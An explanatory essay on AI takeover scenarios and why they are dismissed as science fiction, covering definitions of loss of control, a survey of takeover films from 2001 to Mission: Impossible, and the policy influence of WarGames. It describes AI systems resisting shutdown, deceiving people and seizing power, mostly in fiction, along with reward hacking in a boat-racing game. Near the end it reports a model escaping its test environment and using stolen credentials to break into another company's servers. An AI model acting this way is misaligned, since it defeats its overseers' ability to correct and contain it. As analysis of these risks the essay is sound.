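# Why AI takeover scenarios are dismissed as science fiction

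## What is an AI takeover, and why is the film version said to be impossible?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold decisive power over human affairs and people cannot take it back. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that people should at some stage expect machines to take control, an idea he took from Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines, and found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

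In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned of a more than 10% chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years. Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, then faced questions in Parliament about the dangers and acknowledged risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

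People often dismiss AI takeover as science fiction, and they tend to have one story in mind. Jan Krikke, a writer on technology and Asia, describes it in a column for Asia Times, with *The Terminator* (1984) as the model: an AI becomes conscious, forms intentions, rebels against its creators and turns machines against humanity. The usual argument is that this cannot happen because real AI has no inner self that could become conscious and no robot army to command. How much this argument settles depends on which outcome the speaker means to rule out and on the meaning of several words that the films use loosely.

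### Harm, catastrophe, loss of control, extinction

People on both sides of the debate use terms for very different outcomes interchangeably. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI executive Aidan Gomez, a critic of the warnings, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" as if they meant the same thing. It also notes that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who issues such warnings, seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

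It helps to distinguish four outcomes. Serious harm means deaths, injuries or losses that a society can absorb, as when a driverless car kills a pedestrian. A catastrophe is damage on the scale of a pandemic, after which people are still in charge of the recovery. A lasting loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot regain it, whether or not anyone has died. Extinction is the death of every human.

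An AI takeover is a lasting loss of control in which the AI also gains decisive power. A computer worm that nobody can ever clear off the internet is permanently out of control, but it isn't a takeover because the worm doesn't have decisive power.

Any of these can happen without the others. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction, one involving an AI with goals of its own and the other involving accident and misuse. A malicious group might, for example, use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. To show how easily this sort of thing can go wrong, they cite a program for finding medicines that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Everyone could die that way without an AI ever taking control, and AI systems could also take control while everyone survives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*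 (2026) counts it as loss of control both when AI systems actively undermine control measures and when people passively cede control, with no clear path to regaining it in either case.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how permanent the loss has to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which does not have to be irreversible. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still, including a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that might cover many ordinary software faults. People can therefore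 disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened and each be right under an official definition.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to clarify this by sorting scenarios according to severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). The mildest cases, which they call "deviation", cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. They left out human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide anything, because they found it too uncertain to plot. That is reasonable given their method, but it leaves the central case of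 a takeover off their chart.

"Existential risk" is also defined in different ways. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Swoboda and colleagues limit it to extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate are talking about. A takeover that left humanity alive but permanently powerless could therefore be an existential risk only in Ord's sense.

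### Five words that the films run together

When a machine in a film "wakes up", it seems to gain a mind, feelings, a will and often a body in the same scene, although in ordinary life these come separately.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Skill at solving problems | A chess program | Any experience of the game |
| Agency | Choosing actions over time in pursuit of a goal, whether or not anything is felt | A robot vacuum cleaner that works its way round the chairs and returns to its charger | Much intelligence, or any feeling about dust |
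| Sentience (or consciousness) | The capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure | A newborn baby | Skill at solving problems, and the strength to do much |
| Self-awareness, in the research sense | The ability to represent facts about oneself | A phone that tracks its own battery level and dims its screen to save power | Experience |
| Physical competence | The ability to act on the material world directly, through machinery under one's own control | An automatic car wash | Intelligence and sentience |

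When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an IBM engineer moved the pieces because the computer had no hands. Deep Blue was better at chess than any human alive, but as far as anyone can tell, it had no conscious experience of playing. Krikke uses the match to argue that a machine can surprise experts without intending anything, since Deep Blue was searching a vast space of moves, as its designers had built it to do.

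Sentience without much intelligence is even more familiar. Cosmos' *Like tears in the rain, will sentient AI destroy us?* points out that most living creatures can feel, and very few of them are clever.

The term "self-awareness" causes the most confusion, because film-makers and researchers use it for different things. In films it is the moment a machine becomes conscious. Researchers usually mean something more technical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists "situational awareness" among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, and describes it as a system's ability to access and use information about itself, about how people can modify it, or about its surroundings, such as whether it is being tested. The report defines all these capabilities by their observable outputs and effects, and assumes nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. A headline about a "self-aware"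 AI may therefore describe a laboratory result about situational awareness to readers who think it means the machine is conscious.

Not everyone accepts that intelligence can always exist without sentience. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reports the philosopher Shannon Vallor's view that general intelligence, the broad human sort, presupposes sentience, and that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) contain nothing that could support an experience. If Vallor is right, the chess program is a poor guide to more ambitious machines, because general intelligence would require sentience even if skill at chess does not.

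### The preconditions argument

Written out in steps, the reasoning behind "that is science fiction" looks like this:

1. A takeover needs a sentient machine.
2. A takeover needs a machine that can act physically, through robots, factories or weapons under its own control.
3. Present AI is neither sentient nor physically competent.
4. So AI cannot take over at present, and people can set the warning aside for now.

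This is the preconditions argument, and critics mostly make it in parts. Krikke relies on the first step, and regards the machine that spontaneously wakes up and follows its own aims as a Western idea of the mind projected onto computers. Similarly, the linguist Emily Bender argues in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that current AI tools share little with the thinking, feeling AIs of fiction.

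Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who wrote *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), supports the second step. According to the university's January 2026 summary of his research, an AI could escape human control for good only if it had a physical capability, "like robots", to do its bidding, along with a power source and the infrastructure to maintain itself, so a data centre alone would not be enough. A writer in Discover similarly said the AI would need "some helping hands". The newsletter Understanding AI argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

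These physical conditions differ somewhat. An AI could act in the world through robots or human helpers, and a power supply matters at least as much for keeping control as for seizing it.

Steps 1 and 2 support the conclusion separately. If a takeover requires sentience and no AI is sentient, the number of robots makes no difference, and if it requires physical means that AI lacks, neither does sentience. Anyone who rejects the argument therefore has to answer both conditions. For each one, they can deny that it is necessary, or accept it and reply that AI systems already meet it or are beginning to. Someone might say that sentience is irrelevant but grant that physical means are essential, and then point to the machinery that companies and armies are connecting to AI.

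The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* says that neither sentience nor robots are necessary. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything, and a machine far cleverer than people would need no robotic body, "merely an internet connection". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists different conditions for loss of control. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy these systems in settings that give them the access and opportunity to do damage. The list does not include sentience, or robots as a separate requirement.

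The word "needs" in steps 1 and 2 is unclear unless it is tied to a particular outcome. An AI might need robots to keep lasting control but not to cause serious harm, in which case the argument would answer warnings about the first but not the second. The conclusion also includes the words "for now". What AI lacks today is a reason to set the warning aside only if there will be time to respond once AI has it. In July 2025, Brookings judged that there was "still plenty of time" to solve the problem. That judgement depends on the pace of the technology, so it can go out of date even if the rest of the argument holds.

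### The condition that nobody lists

The film story also requires the machine to want power, a condition the four steps leave out. In *The Terminator*, the defence system Skynet becomes conscious and decides that humans are a threat. Because it gains awareness and a motive together, the audience never has to ask where the motive came from. People who dismiss takeover scenarios often assume the same link, so once they have denied that a machine is conscious, it seems to follow that it cannot want anything.

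Krikke states the condition explicitly and objects to the chain of assumptions that intelligence implies goals, goals imply agency, agency implies will, and will implies the possibility of domination. The Future of Life Institute lists the same condition, which it calls "evil", as a misconception alongside those about consciousness and robots.

Saying that an AI "wants" something can mean that it feels a desire, which requires sentience, or that its behaviour steers towards a result, as a heat-seeking missile steers towards its target, in the Future of Life Institute's example. People who warn of a takeover generally mean the second. They worry about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. They also worry about instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, which are useful for almost any purpose. They argue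 that a system could seek power as a means to some mundane end without feeling any desire for power.

Developers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Mueller sees this as a fault in the reward structure that programmers can find and fix, not a sign of a machine coming alive. The Brookings commentary describes what appears to be the same experiment and agrees that AI systems are tools without purposes of their own, but it treats the circling boat as a small example of an unsolved problem that would become extremely risky in a far more capable system. Their main disagreement is about whether people could still correct the fault when the stakes were higher.

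### Other dismissals in the same words

People who call takeover "science fiction" may be making the preconditions argument or at least three other objections, and a single writer may use several within a few lines. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, describes takeover scenarios as a misunderstanding of AI and, in the next sentence, as a distraction from likelier risks. The first objection is about machines, but the second is about where people put their attention, so it could be correct even if a takeover were possible, provided that other problems were more pressing.

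Calling takeover warnings "industry hype" is a claim about the people who make them. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses AI executives of shifting attention from current harm to potential threats, and of relying more on popular images from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. Bender likewise says that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". But neither a speaker's financial interest nor their sincerity shows whether the danger is real.

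Another objection is that an AI takeover sounds like a film. National Geographic remarks that science fiction has repeatedly depicted machines wiping out humanity, and that some people dismiss the scenario as science fiction. This objection is about where the idea comes from, or at least what it resembles. The resemblance alone does not identify anything that a machine would need for a takeover but lacks.

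## What do the takeover films show, from The Terminator and The Matrix onward?

Stories about artificial servants are far older than cinema. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* traces them back nearly 3,000 years, to the golden handmaidens that the god Hephaestus forges in the *Iliad*, who never rebel. Takeover is a later idea, and an influential early version involves no war. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the novel Turing had in mind, includes a "Book of the Machines", whose fictional author argues that machines are evolving much faster than living things ever did and that people are coming to depend on them. The Erewhonians respond by banning machinery. In a short history of AI on film, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED remarks that Butler barely touched on machine consciousness, which is a little unfair because the Book does raise the possibility. But Butler's machines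 gain power through human dependence, which would happen whether or not they were conscious.

The violent revolt became a staple after Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which also introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial workers who lack only a soul. They kill nearly all of humanity, leaving nobody who knows how to make more robots. The best-known machine of the 1960s, HAL 9000, is much quieter. It is the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), with a calm voice, a red camera eye and no body apart from the spaceship. After reading the lips of two astronauts who are discussing whether to disconnect it, HAL kills everyone on board except one, using a space pod and the life-support controls. The survivor, David Bowman, climbs back in through an airlock and removes its memory piece by piece. HAL is already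 fully running when the audience meets it, so the film has no scene of it waking up. Early in the film, a television interviewer asks whether HAL has real feelings, and Bowman answers that nobody can truthfully say.

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) depicts an actual AI takeover. The US government gives a sealed computer complete control of its nuclear missiles. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, links up with it, and fires missiles when the two governments cut the line. It then makes people do its work, and Soviet agents kill the scientist who built the Soviet machine because the computers demand it. The film ends with Colossus in charge of the world. The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) isn't hostile. Officials have removed human crews from the launch process because too many refused to turn their keys in a drill, and a teenager who thinks he has hacked a games company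 starts the computer on a round of "global thermonuclear war". It tries to win, and stops only after simulating enough wars to conclude that "the only winning move is not to play". Krikke, who ranks *WarGames* among the most influential sources of Western fear of runaway AI, reverses this conclusion in his Asia Times column, saying that mutual annihilation is the winning move.

### Skynet

James Cameron's *The Terminator* followed in 1984. Nearly all of it is a chase through Los Angeles, in which a cyborg played by Arnold Schwarzenegger hunts a waitress, Sarah Connor, whose future son will lead the human resistance. The takeover gets about a minute of dialogue. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent from the future to protect Connor, explains that the military trusted a new defence network to run everything. It "got smart", began to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided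 in a microsecond to exterminate them. After the nuclear war that followed, machines built in automated factories hunted the survivors or rounded them up in camps, where some prisoners had to load the bodies.

In The Terminator, humans have beaten Skynet by 2029. Skynet sends the cyborg back in time as a last attempt to undo its defeat, by killing the resistance leader's mother before he is born. So the cyborg that represents AI takeover on so many posters and news pages comes from a point in the story when the takeover has already failed.

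In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator gives a fuller account of Skynet's rise than the first film does, with dates, and says for the first time that Skynet became self-aware. Kellman and Bahr (2026) retell this account for the Associated Press in *James Cameron tried to warn us*. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and "human decisions are removed from strategic defense". It learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. In the film, its operators then panic and try to shut it down. Skynet launches missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States, and three billion people die.

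Everything Skynet needs for this first strike is in place before it becomes self-aware. The Terminator explains that a company called Cyberdyne had already fitted the stealth bombers with its computers, that the bombers flew perfectly without crews, and that the bill to fund Skynet passed as a result. People had also built the missiles and connected them to Skynet. It needs no humanoid robots to kill three billion people, and it gets the Russians to kill those in America. The robots are used afterward to kill the survivors.

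Skynet's awakening matters to the plot because it frightens the operators into trying to shut the system down, and Skynet attacks to survive. The story would run much the same up to the nuclear war if the operators had panicked over some other strange behaviour and the system had resisted shutdown without feeling anything.

People often conflate the Terminators with Skynet, but they are different. PC Gamer's *Director James Cameron, creator of Skynet and the Terminator, joins the board* recalls Reese's warning that the cyborg "doesn't feel pity, or remorse, or fear", which Reese means as the frightening part. By his description, one of cinema's most famous killer machines is close to the opposite of a machine that has come alive.

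In the second film, Sarah Connor, her son and the reprogrammed Terminator break into Cyberdyne and destroy the research that would lead to Skynet. In the third film (2003), Judgment Day turns out to have been only postponed. The heroes go looking for Skynet's central computer and learn that there isn't one, because Skynet is software spread across ordinary machines all over the world. According to KQED, the war has so far spanned six films, a television series, two web series and countless games.

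### The Matrix

In *The Matrix* (1999), by Lana and Lilly Wachowski, the machines won long ago and most people don't know it. Morpheus, a rebel leader, tells the hero Neo that humanity created AI early in the twenty-first century, "a singular consciousness" that produced a race of machines. Nobody remembers who started the war, but people blackened the sky, hoping to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines now draw energy from human bodies instead, growing people in pods and keeping their minds occupied with a simulation of life in 1999.

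The machines in *The Matrix* use people as a power source, which would not work because a person gives off less energy than the food needed to keep them alive provides. The film is still a more useful picture of what takeover could mean than *The Terminator*, because humanity survives in large numbers and in tolerable comfort but has lost all control of its future. Apollo Research left this outcome off its chart of loss-of-control scenarios.

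The machines act through the pods, the simulation, and flying, many-armed "sentinels" that hunt rebels in the real world. The villain most viewers remember is Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation in the form of a man in a dark suit and sunglasses. Smith confesses that he hates the simulation and can't stand its smell. Such a program has no practical reason to feel disgust, but it makes him a far better villain than an emotionless machine would be. The rebels hack into the simulation, free people a few at a time, and disable sentinels with electromagnetic pulses. The war ends with a truce in the third film, also from 2003. *The Second Renaissance*, an animated prequel from the same year, puts most of the blame on people. In it, the machines establish a prosperous state and ask to join the United Nations, but human governments refuse and then bomb the state.

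### From I, Robot to the Entity

*I, Robot* (2004) borrows its title and its rules from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which every robot must protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. The central computer, VIKI, reasons from the first rule that it must take charge of people because they wage war, poison the planet and can't keep themselves safe. It sends household robots to impose a curfew. VIKI is a clear case of misalignment without malice.

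*Ex Machina* (2014) shows one robot's escape instead of a takeover. Nathan, the founder of a search company, has secretly built a robot called Ava, and he brings in a programmer, Caleb, to judge whether it is conscious. Ava persuades Caleb to help it escape, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb locked in the house. Viewers never learn whether Ava feels anything for Caleb or has only modelled him well.

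*Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) has everything that sceptics complain of. Tony Stark, the superhero Iron Man, wants a system that will keep the peace on Earth. The system, Ultron, becomes conscious while Stark is at a party, searches human history, and decides within minutes that people are the obstacle to peace. It builds itself an army of metal bodies, makes jokes, and lifts a city into the sky to drop it like an asteroid.

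The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), has no body. It began as a cyberweapon, and officials describe it as self-aware. In the opening scene, it shows a Russian submarine crew an enemy vessel that isn't there, and their own torpedo comes back and sinks them. It imitates voices, edits live video and employs a human assassin. By the second film, it has a cult following and is taking over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another, while looking for a bunker where it can survive a nuclear war.

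The genre continued in 2026 with Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, in which a man from the future walks into a Los Angeles diner and recruits the customers to stop a rogue AI. That September, *Cineplexity* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026), a film discussion for the US broadcaster NPR, introduced the older films as works that "feel more real than ever".

| Film | Does the machine wake up? | What does it want? | What does it act through? | How do people fight back? |
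|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* (1968) | No, and nobody knows whether it feels | To complete the mission and avoid disconnection | The ship's doors, pods and life support | An astronaut removes its memory |
| *Colossus* (1970) | Not explicitly; it outgrows its design soon after going live | To end war by ruling | Nuclear missiles, cameras, and people who obey it | Technicians secretly disarm missiles, and it catches them |
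| *WarGames* (1983) | No | To win a game | The missile command system | They have it play until it learns that nobody can win |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Yes, with an exact time in the second film | To survive | Nuclear missiles, then robots from automated factories | Guerrilla war, then sabotage of the research behind it |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | Yes, before the story starts | To survive, for which it needs energy | Pods, a simulated world, armed machines | Hackers enter the simulation and free people |
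| *I, Robot* (2004) | Gradually, as it reinterprets its rules | To protect humanity from itself | Household robots | A detective, a scientist and one friendly robot destroy it |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Unclear; this is what Caleb has to judge | To get out | Its own body, and a man it wins over | Its maker attacks it with a metal bar and dies |
| *Age of Ultron* (2015) | Yes, on screen | Peace through human extinction | An army of robot bodies | Superheroes destroy the bodies one by one |
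| *Mission: Impossible* (2023, 2025) | Yes, before the story starts | To survive and be rid of humanity | Hacked networks, fakes, human followers, nuclear arsenals | Spies trap it in a storage device |

Only four of the nine rows have a plain yes in the column on waking up. In four rows, the machine's main weapon is a nuclear arsenal that people built and put within its reach. (Ultron also goes after the launch codes, but another AI keeps changing them.) Four of the machines have no robots, and two of those, Colossus and the Entity, get most of what they want by frightening, fooling or recruiting people. When technicians secretly try to disarm the missiles, Colossus detonates two warheads in their silos. To take control, it then needs only to offer the world a choice between peace under its rule and death.

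The stereotype of a malicious machine that wakes up and raises a metal army fits Ultron well, but it fits Skynet only after the war in *The Terminator* has begun. Skynet started that war by firing nuclear missiles that the government had connected to it, so it didn't need a robot army. A screenplay is no evidence that a government would connect its missiles to a computer in this way, or that the computer would fire them. But people who reject takeover because no robot army exists are misremembering what the films show.

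### A villain needs a face

People remember the Terminator's metal skeleton and forget Skynet's nuclear missiles, mostly because the films show the skeleton. In both *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, the takeover has already happened when the action begins, and a character has to explain it to someone who wasn't there. A network that decides humanity's fate in a microsecond leaves nothing to film, but the war afterwards is a fight that either side might win.

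The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general problem "good-story bias". People judge which futures are likely partly from stories, and writers choose stories because they are interesting. A film in which humanity dies without warning and nobody fights back would be short. So the enemy must be strong enough to threaten everyone but careless enough to leave survivors. In The Terminator, Skynet also has a time machine that the human resistance uses against it.

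The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* in 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The report gives several reasons why AIs in fiction often look human. People in the West regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings, including angels and gods, in human form. Fictional machines often do human jobs, so a metal translator or servant looks like the person it replaces. Film and television also need something to show on screen, and an actor is the cheapest and most expressive option, but actors bring human emotions to the role. The report adds that conflict holds an audience better than harmony, which is why engaging utopias are so hard to write.

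Financial incentives then keep the pattern going. The report quotes Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve films based on past films, so that "the system abhors originality". A successful killer-robot film gives studios a reason to approve another.

Novels and short stories help test whether the medium explains the bodies and battles in takeover films, because prose writers don't have to photograph anything. If it does, print should have more takeovers without them, and it does have some good ones. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground and depend entirely on a vast system that they come to worship, until it breaks down. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) must guard people from harm, and they do it so strictly that they forbid anything interesting and drug those who object until they are happy. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels,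 kindly, bodiless Minds run a whole civilisation. Films can also do without a body. Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a love story rather than a takeover film, presents its AI through little more than Scarlett Johansson's voice.

The machine's awakening solves a scriptwriter's problem. The plot needs a moment when a working machine becomes an enemy, and "it became self-aware" provides one in three words. A realistic account of how training can leave a system with the wrong objective would take much longer, and the audience has come for the action. Cameron also seems to have imagined the machine's body first. Kellman and Bahr write that, according to legend, *The Terminator* began with a fever dream during a bout of food sickness. Cameron has described the image as a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire. The defence network was added later to explain the skeleton's origin.

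### Surveys of AI in fiction

A handful of famous films could be a misleading sample, and some researchers have looked more widely. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, drew on 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
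| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its makers |

Cave and Dihal pair four hopes about AI with four fears, and argue that whether people keep control decides which side of each pair they end up on. Uprising is one of the fears, and its matching hope is power over other people. The films fit this pairing well, since Colossus, Skynet, the *WarGames* computer and the Entity all start out as weapons or defence systems built to gain an advantage over an enemy.

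The Royal Society report used a different method and also found control to be a central theme. It draws on four workshops held between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 participants from AI research, literary and film studies, journalism, politics and business. One speaker had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. The participants judged that popular portrayals focus on bodies and tend towards either utopia or catastrophe. These findings are informed opinion more than measurement, as the report describes itself as a record of the workshops' main insights and does not claim to be a systematic review. It covers only the English-speaking West, especially Britain.

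Cave, Dihal and two colleagues later identified 116 characters who create an AI in the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020, and only nine of them were women. Many of the creators are lone geniuses, like Nathan in *Ex Machina* and Tony Stark, though armies and large corporations build fictional AI too. Scientists consider it unlikely that a lone genius would create AI. The Royal Society report also objects that in *Ex Machina*, the person who decides whether a female robot has human-like intelligence is a man with no expertise in the question, whom Nathan has picked because he will find the robot attractive.

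Engineers seem to draw on different fictional machines than film-goers do. The robotics researcher Omar Mubin and colleagues searched engineering papers for 21 well-known fictional robots and found 121 mentions. Pixar's WALL-E came first with 20, while HAL had 15 and the Terminator had two. Sixty of the mentions were utopian and only 21 dystopian, though Mubin and colleagues suspected that engineers might be avoiding the darker examples. According to the Royal Society report, the British press favours images of the Terminator for articles on AI safety.

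### Friendlier robots, with exceptions

Japan is the usual counter-example. According to the Royal Society report, the machine that most often represents AI there is Doraemon, a friendly, podgy blue robot cat. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a comic that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a giant robot with no will of its own that obeys whoever holds the remote control. Like Hollywood, these stories favour robots with bodies, but Japanese robots tend to be companions or tools and are seldom resentful slaves.

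Krikke relies heavily on this contrast. He argues that the West is anxious about AI because of its films and philosophy, while people in Asia usually treat the same technologies as tools and infrastructure. The fictional evidence for this broad claim is thin. The Royal Society report offers its Japanese examples as a reason for further research, which was only just beginning. Even the Doraemon series includes a takeover story. In the 1993 film *Nobita and the Tin Labyrinth*, Doraemon and his friends visit a planet where an inventive robot has rebelled and locked up the humans.

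The Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974) told a stranger version of the story ten years before *The Terminator*. The inhabitants of a distant planet have built robots that can improve other robots. These robots decide to improve their makers too, by removing whatever prevents them from being happy, including the urge to have children. The population dies out, apart from the descendants of those who were on a space station at the time. The robots cause this without war or hatred, because they are trying to help but have bad instructions.

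### What James Cameron says now

Cameron regularly comments on real AI, and reporters usually bring up Skynet when he does. In an Australian television interview that appears in RNZ's *James Cameron opens up on AI, future Terminator films*, he said "I warned you guys" and added that the world was on the brink of what had been science fiction in the 1980s. Kellman and Bahr quote a 2024 video in which he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing".

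Cameron's more detailed warnings are about weapons and speed. In 2023 he told the Canadian network CTV that the weaponisation of AI was the biggest danger, because it leaves "no ability to de-escalate". GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"* reports remarks he made to Rolling Stone in August 2025, when he warned about joining AI to weapons systems, including nuclear defence. He said decisions in such a war would have to come so fast that only a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, could keep up, and he hoped that people would be wise enough to keep a human involved. None of this requires the machine to become self-aware. In his own story, people take themselves out of the decision before that happens, on 29 August.

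Cameron is a film-maker with a franchise to look after, and his opinion carries no special technical weight. He does not oppose AI. In 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, and The A.V. Club reports that he has been learning to use generative tools for his own films. But he objects to replacing actors, and told CBS News that using AI to make up a character and a performance without an actor was "horrifying".

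After an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, people began to call 22 July "Skynet Day", a name taken from Cameron's films. Kellman and Bahr, who report the nickname, caution that the Skynet of the films is not at hand. Cameron had already told CNN in August 2025 that he was stuck on the new Terminator film he is supposed to be writing: "I don't know what to say that won't be overtaken by real events" (The Express Tribune, 2025).

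## Have the films changed what the public and lawmakers believe?

The most familiar evidence that films about AI affect real decisions is two stories about US presidents who each watched such a film at Camp David and later signed an order about computers. The film mattered much more in one case than in the other. Neither case shows what ordinary people believe, but experiments, surveys and, from the autumn of 2026, many opinion polls bear on that.

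### Reagan and WarGames

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it the next night. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, a friend of his parents. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Reagan put down his notes and recounted the plot while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like this could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

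Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145. It gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, the leading role in protecting sensitive government computers. Congress later passed a law to limit the agency's role.

Kaplan, who drew on interviews and documents in the Reagan Library, concludes that the film directly influenced policy. He makes a good case that Reagan's question set off a review, but it is less clear that the directive depended on it. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft with an internal memo attached. According to the memo, a working group had begun meeting on 29 August 1983 to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications, and the decision to add computers had changed its scope significantly. The meetings began twelve weeks after the screening,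 which fits Kaplan's account but would also fit a routine update of a six-year-old policy.

Neither the memo nor the published text of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), mentions the film. The directive refers to advances in microelectronics and to foreign spying. A news report in The Harvard Crimson (1984) attributed it to intelligence that the Soviet Union was eavesdropping on information about the space shuttle. The film's absence is weak evidence that it had no influence, since officials were unlikely to cite a comedy-thriller as grounds for a national security directive.

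Vessey could answer within a week because people in the government already knew the answer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers. Ware later advised the *WarGames* screenwriters and told them that some officers left military computers open to outside access so they could work from home at weekends. The president had learned from a film about a risk that an expert had been warning of for 16 years without much success.

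New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) credits *WarGames* with leading to a law that grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, still the main US anti-hacking law. Members of Congress did watch clips of the film in hearings, which shows that they found it a useful illustration but not that it changed any votes.

Officials also responded only to the hacking in the plot, even though this is the best case of an AI film changing policy. Reagan's question led to a policy about break-ins like the teenager's, but not about giving a computer control of the launch process. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one model for the film's hero, tells MEL Magazine that the film also led both superpowers to put more humans back in the loop, but the published directive contains no such measure. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film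 with Reagan, denies that films shaped the president's views on nuclear weapons at all.

### Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, one weekend at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

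Biden was already discussing AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, before the film opened in July. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before the order, including two by the Cabinet and two by the president's science advisers. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien link the order's provisions on labelling AI-generated content to his worry about fakes.

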